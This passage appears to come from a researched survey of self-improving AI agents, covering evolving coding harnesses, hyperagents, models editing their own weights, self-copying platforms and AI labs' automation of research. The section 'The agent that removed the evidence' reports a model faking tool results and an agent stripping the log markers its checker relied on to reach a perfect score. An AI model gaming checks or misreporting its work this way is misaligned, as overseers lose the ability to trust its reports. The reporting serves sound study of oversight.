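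A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, still more than double the first agent's score. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the full benchmark doesn't seem to be harder, and the drop probably comes from choosing the best of many agents on the same few tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, so its gains clearly weren't limited to SWE-bench.

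The gains carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the harness that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, although the second is weak evidence at best.

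The low starting point also made a large gain easier. Human developers had already built similar features into other coding agents. The evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench result had been checked at the time, but it fell short of the best closed-source agents. The experiment shows that an agent can find useful features for itself, but a company that already has a good harness shouldn't expect to gain 30 points.

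To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each change builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

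The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system barely improved, because one poor modification made all the later ones harder. Even in the full version, only 51.3% of the agents produced could still edit code after self-modification, compared with 32.5% without the archive.

The third row matters most for level 3. In that version, the first agent modifies all the others and never gets better at doing so. It still reached 39% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points compared with 30 for the full system. The other 11 points are the best estimate of what the system gained by letting improved agents make the next improvements.

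That estimate doesn't account for cost. The full run took about two weeks and $22,000, while the version with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the 11-point gap came from better self-modification and how much from extra spending, although the fixed version's progress had slowed early, so another $12,000 might not have helped it much. Three repeat runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap there is unlikely to be luck.

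The agents could not edit the instruction step, the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, the model's weights, or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues left the search procedure fixed because evaluating a new one would require running a whole search with it, which costs up to $22,000 each time on SWE-bench.

### The agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but it had not run any.

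To detect this, the researchers had the harness put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in text the model itself had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to two points per task, one for avoiding such imitations and one for using tools in every call to the model. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks.

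After 150 iterations, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried ways of dealing with invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The checker could no longer detect invented tool results, but the model could still produce them.

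The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see it. Hiding the code wasn't enough in this case because the checker relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. The log needs the same protection as the test, so a company that lets its invoice agent edit itself should have separate software record what the agent does.

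### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own score as a guide to how good its children will be. This works only if agents that solve coding tasks well are also good at modifying themselves, and some aren't. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its three children solve 25%, 30% and 35%, while agent B solves 35% and its two children solve 45% and 50%. A has a higher score than B, but B's line is improving and A's doesn't seem to be.

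This measure is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, but it has two drawbacks. A new agent has no descendants, so the evidence arrives late and costs money to collect. Good descendants also don't prove that an agent makes good modifications, because they inherit the rest of its harness too. An excellent agent that makes poor modifications could still have better descendants than a weak agent that makes good ones.

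Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long search by changing its tools while it works on a task. For example, an agent tracing a fault through an unfamiliar file format might write a small program to read the format, then use it for the rest of the task. This costs much less than two weeks of evolution, and the new tool suits the problem. But changing tools this way counts as self-evolution only if the agent keeps the new tool for later tasks.

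### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine prompts o1 for ways to make a better coding agent, which helps little if the agent has a different job. *Hyperagents*, a project at Meta, tested the system unchanged on two other kinds of task. In one, an agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The median test score was zero on both. Scores rose sharply when people rewrote the instructions for the new tasks.

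A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent's code and its own. The meta agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. Later versions can have different prompts, tools, memory and control flow, which they use to make the next modifications.

| Version | Paper review, accuracy | Robot reward design, score |
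|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by people | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

Except for the starting agent's, these figures are medians of five runs on tasks the agents did not see during the search. For the robot test, agents practised designing rewards for walking forward, then had to design one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the version with human-written instructions often produced rewards that only made it stand tall.

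The zeros in the table exaggerate the gain on paper review. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the rise to 71% came from learning the right one. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50% on a balanced set of papers. The difference between hyperagents and the version with human-written instructions is not statistically significant on either task, but the result does show that the system can replace the human work of writing those instructions. On Polyglot, where the original instructions already suited the task, hyperagents had no clear advantage.

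Some of the changes to the meta agent look like good engineering practice. Without being told to, hyperagents built a log of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions about what had worked. According to one memory entry, a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, which cut its accuracy to 52%. The entry added that the next version needed explicit grounds for rejection. In another case, the meta agent detected that a reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, and its correction raised the reviewer's accuracy from 49% to 63%.

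In the main experiments, hyperagents could not edit the evaluation or the choice of parent. A smaller experiment let them edit the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, they arrived at versions of a well-known method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own formula. None of these differences is statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that hyperagents can design a better search than people.

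### Does the revised improver beat the old one?

A higher score at the end of a run doesn't show that the improver got better. *Hyperagents* reports an experiment close to the test for recursion described earlier, in which the old and new improvers work on the same agent.

The researchers took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new job, producing an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver so that it could no longer change, and let it generate up to 50 new task agents. Their measure is the test score of the best agent it produced minus the score of the agent it started from:

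imp@50 = max(score of A₁, …, score of A₅₀) − score of A₀

The best of the 50 is chosen using a validation set that is separate from the test set. Swapping the parts also made it possible to check whether the benefit came from the improver or from the task agent that had evolved alongside it.

| Improver | Starting task agent | Median gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
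| Original | Evolved | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

The most important comparison is between the first and third rows, where both improvers started from the same task agent and had 50 iterations. The evolved improver did far better, on a kind of task it had never worked on. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing on mathematics grading, even those that had evolved under human-written instructions for the earlier tasks.

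A revised improver beat the original at an equal number of iterations. It has not been shown to do so with equal compute, because an evolved improver may call the model more often within each iteration, up to a time limit. *Hyperagents* leaves a comparison with equal compute to future work.

The 62-point gap is also misleading. As with paper review, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Much of the gap may exist because the other improver fixed this fairly simple problem, while the original improver usually failed to.

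The advantage also shrank over a longer run in which both improvers could keep changing. After 200 iterations, hyperagents that started with the evolved improver had reached 64% and those that started from scratch 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evolved improver gave its agents a head start, but there is little sign that it improved their final results. Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and the paper does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

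This is still the most direct evidence for recursion among the systems described here, because it measures the improver separately from the agent it improves. A stronger test would start from an agent that already produced valid answers and give both improvers the same number of tokens. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens, roughly 60% of them to test the agents.

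### When a model edits its own weights

All of these systems change the harness but not the model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did the reverse. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, a copy of its own weights and asked it to improve them.

Training normally changes weights through an optimiser, an algorithm that calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Fan and colleagues blocked this, so the model had to decide what to change and write code to do it. It could see its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, inspect its internal activity while it answered, and compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Each session allowed up to 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code.

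The model's main weakness was that it often failed to stop. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Any answer unfinished at the limit counted as wrong.

In one session, the model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. The average difference gave it a direction, u, that seemed to be associated with not stopping. It then weakened this direction slightly in two of the weight matrices in its eighth layer:

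W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

Here W is a matrix of weights, u has length 1, and uuᵀW is the part of W that produces output along u. The edit removes 5% of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 problems the model had not seen, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Larger gains came after Fan and colleagues added a check. Before the model decided whether to submit an edit, separate software tested the edit on practice problems that the model could not access. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the submitted edits gave significant gains on the 490 unseen problems, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had fixed the comparison in advance and both versions of the model answered each problem eight times with the same random seeds.

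The edit behind the 6.6-point gain added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so the model may have improved only at finishing its answers, not at mathematics. That is still a real improvement, since an answer stuck in a loop would fail at any token limit. But it doesn't show that a model can write new knowledge or reasoning skills into its own weights.

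When a model fails to improve itself, it may be bad at editing, or there may be no simple edit that would help. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by replacing eight rows of one weight matrix with noise. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found the right matrix, where the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices.

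Accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also worked on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. The model had found the damaged matrix, but it had also made unnecessary changes to healthy ones. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but each of the smaller models had only one session on its own weights, and all the models come from one family.

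The work is a borderline case on the scale used here. An agent that edits its own weights could also change how it makes the next edit. But in these experiments the unedited model did all the editing, and each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so none built on an earlier success. Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session on itself, which would put the system at level 3. Each of the larger gains came from a session of a few hours on a single GPU, so trying this would take far less compute than training a successor model.

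## Can a whole platform change itself?

The agents described so far rewrote a single codebase, mostly between test runs, when nobody was relying on it. A level 4 platform has to start and coordinate changes to many components, including its improver, while people are using them. The closest existing systems each meet only some of these conditions.

### What a platform needs

Most of the difficulty comes from dependencies between components. According to *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, improving one part may leave the whole system no better, because the new version may not fit the other parts or the bottleneck may be spread across several of them. A platform therefore needs a record of dependencies. At the company with the invoice agent, the record would show that this agent writes amounts to the ledger and that the payment and forecasting agents read them.

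The platform also has to track which versions work together, since a rollback must restore them as a set. If each of these three agents has had four versions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, and the company has probably run only a few of them.

Live migration means changing the platform without stopping it. Engineers often do this by adding a new field to the shared data beside the old one and filling in both. Each agent can then switch to the new field separately, and engineers remove the old field once nothing reads it. Until then, the same fact is stored in two places, and the copies may differ.

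Finally, a platform needs a rule for conflicts between simultaneous changes, because two good changes can make a bad combination.

### Two repairs that fail together

Suppose a supplier starts billing in pence. Its next invoice is for 120,000, which means £1,200, but the platform queues a payment of £120,000. An alarm blocks the payment and triggers two repair programs, one for the invoice agent and one for the payment agent. The first makes the invoice agent divide this supplier's amounts by 100 before writing them to the ledger. The second makes the payment agent divide them by 100 after reading them. Each program tests its repair with the current version of the other agent, and both tests produce the correct payment.

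| Invoice agent | Payment agent | Amount in the ledger | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Repaired | Old | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Old | Repaired | £120,000 | £1,200 |
| Repaired | Repaired | £1,200 | £12 |

With both repairs live, the company pays £12. Version-control software finds no conflict, because the edits are in different files, and nothing crashes, because £12 is a valid payment. Rollback can fail in the same way. Undoing just one repair would fix the problem, but if each program undoes its own, the company is back to paying £120,000.

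The dependency record would show that both repairs affect the same amount. The platform could then queue the changes and test each one on top of those it has already accepted. If the invoice repair goes first, the payment repair fails its test and the platform rejects it. Ten simultaneous changes would need ten tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,023.

A queue favours whichever change arrives first, even if a later one is better. If the payment repair had arrived first, the platform would have accepted it and rejected the invoice repair. The supplier would get the right payment, but the ledger would still contain £120,000, and the forecasting agent would predict a cash shortage. To choose the better repair, the platform has to check every agent that uses the amount.

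### Improving several components together

Researchers have measured interactions of this kind inside a single agent's harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise every part of a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. The coding agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then added the evolved parts to the original harness one at a time.

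| Evolved part added to the original harness | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 points |
| Tools | +3.3 points |
| Middleware (code that runs around the model's calls and actions) | +2.2 points |
| System prompt | −2.3 points |
| All four | +7.3 points |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the parts interfere with each other because the combined gain of 7.3 points is smaller than the sum of the three positive gains, 11.1. But that sum leaves out the prompt's loss of 2.3 points. Including it lowers the sum to 8.8, which exceeds the combined gain by 1.5 points, or little more than one task out of 89.

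The results on the 30 hardest tasks are better evidence of interference. Memory alone reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the full harness. The proposed explanation is that the memory, middleware and prompt each make the agent recheck its work before finishing, which wastes time. This is plausible, but the difference is only three tasks and comes from a single run of the evolution process.

The agent that made the edits was also poor at predicting what they would break. Before each new round of tests, it listed the tasks it expected its edits to fix and those they might break. It predicted 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the new failures. A platform can't rely on its improver to predict what else a change will affect, which is another reason to keep a separate record of dependencies.

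Other parts help only in combination. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that adding a ledger to the harness of a 9-billion-parameter model made no measurable difference. Adding both the ledger and a file of lessons raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on held-out tasks. A system that tried one addition at a time and kept only those that helped would have discarded the ledger.

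The order of changes can cause a similar mistake, as *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) explains. Suppose refining the prompts raises workflow A's score from 60% to 65% and workflow B's from 55% to 75%. A system that chooses the workflow first will choose A and never test B with refined prompts.

*Space-X* (2026) compares joint and separate improvement more directly by evolving three versions of an agent for spatial tasks, each with the same budget. One version could change its tools for perception and geometry, another its rules for using evidence, and the third both. The third did best on all three benchmarks. In *RSIV-Harness* (2026), a complete evolved harness likewise scored better on five metrics than every version with only one evolved part.

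Adapting the model as well as the harness can help. *HarnessForge* (2026) describes a system that adapts the two to each other. Leaving out the harness changes lowered scores by about 3 points in the first round and 5 or 6 in the third, depending on the benchmark. Leaving out the model changes lowered scores by up to 3 points in the final round.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *HarnessCompass* that editing every part of a harness in one pass makes the edits interfere with each other. Their system instead evolves two copies of the harness. It changes only executable parts, such as tools and middleware, in one copy and only guidance, such as prompts and memory, in the other. It then keeps the copy that scores better and adds useful edits from the other that don't duplicate or conflict with its own. If both copies changed the same file, the system keeps the better copy's edit.

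Adding this merging step raised the score on 450 unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks from 55.8% to 60.4%. The method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* scored 54.7% on the same tasks. Merging may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because HarnessCompass also restricts edits to general improvements and collects feedback from the agent.

These results are compatible, because HarnessCompass also eventually combines changes to several components. They are good evidence for developing components in the same process, but they don't show whether one improver should edit all the components in the same pass. A fair test would give both approaches the same budget and keep all other conditions the same.

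HarnessCompass also doesn't test the merged harness before accepting it. Its published algorithm accepts the merged harness if the better copy beat the old harness, and doesn't run the merged version until the next round. On a live platform with the pence repairs, the £12 payments would already have gone out by then. Wei and colleagues recommend validating the combined behaviour before adopting it.

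All of these experiments took place offline. Teams of agents add further dependencies. For example, *CoEvolve* (2026) addresses the mismatch when rules for collaboration change but the memories that support them do not.

### The vision of self-evolving computing systems

In 2022, Weyns and colleagues proposed an evolution engine that would cover a whole live platform. It would keep an up-to-date model of the platform's architecture, goals and surroundings, and experiment on that model in a sandbox.

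In an imagined city transport system, for example, the operator adds a goal of reducing pollution. The engine searches a "computing warehouse", a catalogue of software components that people have written, and finds a module for pollution sensors. The module comes with a data sheet and a usage guide that explains how to install it. In the sandbox, the engine could then generate several variants of the current design, keep the best, and repeat the process from there.

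The chosen architecture changes several components at once. The tracking platform collects pollution readings, the learning software uses them, and the adaptation manager balances the new goal against the existing ones. The engine then replaces the running architecture, and the system can start redirecting traffic away from polluted areas.

This plan depends on some demanding assumptions. Different makers must describe their components in a shared vocabulary, or the engine won't find the right one. Language models make this less necessary, since they can read ordinary documentation and write missing components. The engine's model must also match the real city, and language models help less with that. If the engine's model is wrong about how drivers respond to a traffic sign, an architecture can succeed in the sandbox but cause a traffic jam on real roads.

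The engine also needs a way to score each architecture. Image quality is fairly easy to measure, but a system could meet a goal of reducing pollution in a way that harms the city, such as by making it impossible for people to get to work. Weyns and colleagues therefore let people set goals and constraints, and choose between designs where necessary. A field worker may also have to activate the sensors. The proposal includes no working implementation, and the engine doesn't evolve itself.

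### The nearest real systems

Outside the research pipelines of AI laboratories, two kinds of system come closest to a whole platform that changes itself. Some agent platforms can change parts of themselves while in service. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, designed an experimental machine to maintain, change and copy itself.

| System | What it can change | What comes from outside | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
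| MOSS | The source code of an assistant's harness | The user's approval and a fixed repair procedure | It can't change its improver |
| Hermes Agent | Its skills and memory | Changes to the harness | Its changes reach too few components |
| DeepSeek Harness | Any plug-in, including the agent loop | The decision to keep a new plug-in | It doesn't coordinate lasting changes |
| Dalek | Its parts, and the runtime of its copies | Tasks, diagnoses and verdicts | It doesn't start its own changes |

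#### MOSS

MOSS rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The argument for editing source code is that prompts can't fix every fault. If the harness delivers a message to the wrong place, for example, better instructions to the model won't help.

A scheduled scan scores recent conversations and collects the weak passages in a batch, and users can add others. After a start command, an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, diagnoses the failures, plans a repair and edits the code, with reviews after the plan and after the edit. A fixed program controls the order of these steps. MOSS then builds a new version of the assistant and reruns the failed tasks on isolated copies.

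If the user approves the new version, a separate program on the host computer swaps it in. The user's conversations, memory and credentials survive because they are stored outside the part that MOSS replaces. The program then checks the new version's health every five seconds for 90 seconds. If the new version passes three checks in a row, the swap is complete. Otherwise, the program restores the last version that worked. These checks can detect an assistant that has stopped running, but not one that still runs and wrongly pays suppliers £12.

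In the published test, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round. The repair added 177 lines of code across three files. It gave the model a hint when a command returned data about several items, and blocked a way of combining lookups that had mixed up their results. The model stayed the same, so the improvement was in the harness.

The test was also small. It used two tasks, each in Chinese and English, and only one of the four average scores reached the pass mark of 0.75. MOSS had received these same tasks as the failures to fix, so the scores don't show whether it got better or worse at other work. In normal use, a person approves each new version, which would put MOSS at level 1 despite the amount of code it can edit. The researchers automated this approval for the test, which would put MOSS at level 2 because its repair procedure stays fixed.

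#### Skills and plug-ins

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, writes skills after complex tasks, revises them as it uses them, and manages its own memory. According to *MOSS*, these changes don't extend to Hermes's prompts or harness. A companion project does evolve prompts and code, and it requires each variant to pass the full test suite. OpenClaw also has skills and a lasting memory, but *MOSS* describes it as largely static once deployed.

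Skills are easy to inspect and remove. But according to *MOSS*, the model has to reread them, and it follows each one less reliably as they accumulate. Code doesn't depend on the model's attention in this way. The argument is reasonable, but the test of MOSS didn't measure how quickly skills lose their effect.

Plug-in harnesses make more of the system replaceable. In DeepSeek Harness, every component is a plug-in, including the loop that runs the agent. But Xie notes that a plug-in the model creates while running disappears on restart unless someone adds it to the configuration. Another system, Cordis, can replace components without a restart. It activates components based on their declared dependencies and stores a way to undo each effect. This provides much of what live migration requires, but something else still has to decide what to change.

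Plug-ins work together only if they use the same format for the data they exchange. Wei and colleagues caution that a shared format doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. Both pence repairs would fit the format, since each agent still receives a number and passes one on.

Keeping a new plug-in can soon save more tokens than creating it uses. In one test that Wei and colleagues describe, Codex wrote reusable tools during the first of several similar spreadsheet tasks. This reduced its tool calls on that task from 13 to 3, but the task took 55% longer and used 16% more tokens. From the second task onwards, the total saving exceeded the extra tokens used on the first, and after five tasks it was about 110,000 tokens. The size of the saving is uncertain because the source gives two inconsistent figures for token use on the first task.

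#### Dalek

Dalek is based on John von Neumann's 1948 design for a machine that builds copies of itself:

E = (A + B + C + D) + G

A is a constructor, B is a copier, C is a controller, and D is a payload, which can be any other machinery. G is a description of all four. The constructor builds a new machine from G, and the copier gives that machine its own copy of G. In Dalek, D contains a language model, which writes new parts, and a compiler, which tests them.

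Dalek keeps a permanent log of every change to its parts and a registry of the parts it should have. When Xie deleted the record of one component, Dalek compared its actual parts with the registry and rebuilt the missing component.

In another experiment, Xie asked the machine to write and read a file, although it had no tool for this. The model wrote a tool that passed its tests on the third try, and the whole task took about ninety seconds. When the machine copied itself, the copy included the new tool. In an earlier attempt, the model had written code that worked only for that one task. Xie corrected this by rewriting the model's instructions, so a person made this improvement to how the system writes tools.

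Xie also set up three machines that monitored each other, then shut one down. One of the others detected the loss but couldn't restart it, because the model had written the restart command in the wrong format. The faulty part had passed its test before installation. Xie sent the machine a diagnosis that included the fault's location, and the model replaced the part in about 70 seconds.

The design allows the model to rewrite the loop in which it runs, but none of the experiments tested this. Xie showed that a machine could pass a changed runtime, the program that runs all its parts, to its child and grandchild. But Xie wrote that change, and it only added a mark to the log. A running machine can't replace its own runtime. The new runtime takes effect in a copy, which starts with an empty log, so a business would still need a way to transfer its records.

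These experiments show that the mechanisms can work, but not how often they do, because Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once. All changes to Dalek's parts go through one component, so if that component fails without a replacement, Dalek can no longer repair itself. A message that crashes the runtime is just as serious, because each time a neighbour restarts the machine, it processes the unfinished message again and crashes.

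## How much of the building of new models do AI laboratories leave to AI?

Unlike the platforms described so far, an AI laboratory trains its own models. It can also change the harness, the training data, the trainer and the tools its staff use to improve all of these. If a laboratory and its models count as one system, that system changes itself with every release. The models' share of the work varies widely between stages such as writing code and choosing what to try next.

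Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories, which sell the models they describe. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, came out on 4 June 2026, as the company was preparing to go public, according to Nolan (2026). Favaro and Clark also want the industry to have the option of pausing, which would be unusual in sales material. They divide the company's history into five stages.

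| Period | Stage | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Building the first Claude | People write the code and documents |
| 2023–2025 | Chatbots | People copy short pieces of generated code into their editors |
| 2025–2026 | Coding agents | Agents write and edit code, sometimes whole files |
| Mid-2026 | Autonomous agents | Agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents |
| No date given | Closing the loop | Agents build and train models themselves |

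Until now, each stage has moved more of the labour to AI. Closing the loop would also move the decisions.

### Writing and checking code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. By May 2026, its share was above 80%. This figure counts only production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. People typed only part of the rest, because software generates some of it automatically. The company's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

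The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 20% of that code, each engineer still wrote 1.6 times as much as in 2024 (0.2 × 8). If they wrote 10%, each wrote 0.8 times as much. So it is unclear whether people at Anthropic write less code than they used to, although one employee reported having written none for about five months.

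Anthropic acknowledges that 8 times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model that spring, than they would without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

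Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have paid an engineer to spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than that time would have cost.

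Writing code is also only part of building a model. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the overall speed-up when one part of a process gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the time that this part used to take, and k is how many times faster it has become. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and is now 8 times faster, the engineer's work as a whole is about 1.8 times faster. If writing code took only 30% of the time, the work as a whole is about 1.4 times faster.

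Human code review is now one of the slow steps in development at Anthropic, so an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This makes it a useful filter, since the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

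### Running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

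eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends an afternoon on a mistaken idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had grown as well, so agents can't take all the credit.

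In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first deadline. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

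The published evidence only partly supports this claim. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over the last six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. This fits "under human direction", though these tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

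Agents have also taken over some of the help that researchers used to give each other. Attendance fell in 2026 at sessions where several OpenAI teams helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is modest but hard to exaggerate, because people presumably stop coming when they can get an answer faster elsewhere.

### Optimising towards a fixed goal

Agents do especially well when a person has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these gains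 don't carry over to the company's real training runs.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this kind of work on systems that Google actually uses. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects earlier versions and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
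2. Gemini models propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each edited program and scores it.
4. Promising versions go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

One of its programs improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. According to Google, this recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total saving is much smaller because the routine is only part of training (Amdahl's law). Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the routine's own time by about 19%, so a total saving of 1% means it took up only about 5% of training time.

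AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helps to train later versions of Gemini, so its gains feed back into the system that produced them. But a 1% reduction in training time does little to make the next AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. Its developers said the gains were moderate and the feedback loop took months. People also choose the problem and write the evaluator, so the method works only where someone can define a good score.

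MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, described a similar loop when it released its M2.7 model in March 2026. M2.7 revised a coding harness for more than 100 rounds without help. In each round it analysed failures, planned a change, edited the code, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the result. It found better settings for the model's randomness, added a check for agents stuck in a loop, and added an instruction to look for the same bug in other files. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. Some of that gain may come from fitting the tests, as probably happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot.

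MiniMax estimates that its own M2.7 model handles 30% to 50% of the workflow in one of its research teams, including monitoring experiments and finding bugs, while people make the important decisions. The estimate depends on how the company divides up the work.

### Open-ended research

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem instead of a program to optimise. The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. If the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, it may copy their mistakes. Researchers measure success by how much of the possible gain they recover:

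gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 70%.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computation and 800 hours of combined working time, about ten times as many hours as the researchers had if each worked 40. The agents proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, but people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

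*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that had a much less impressive result. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a model. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing the technique or had internet access.

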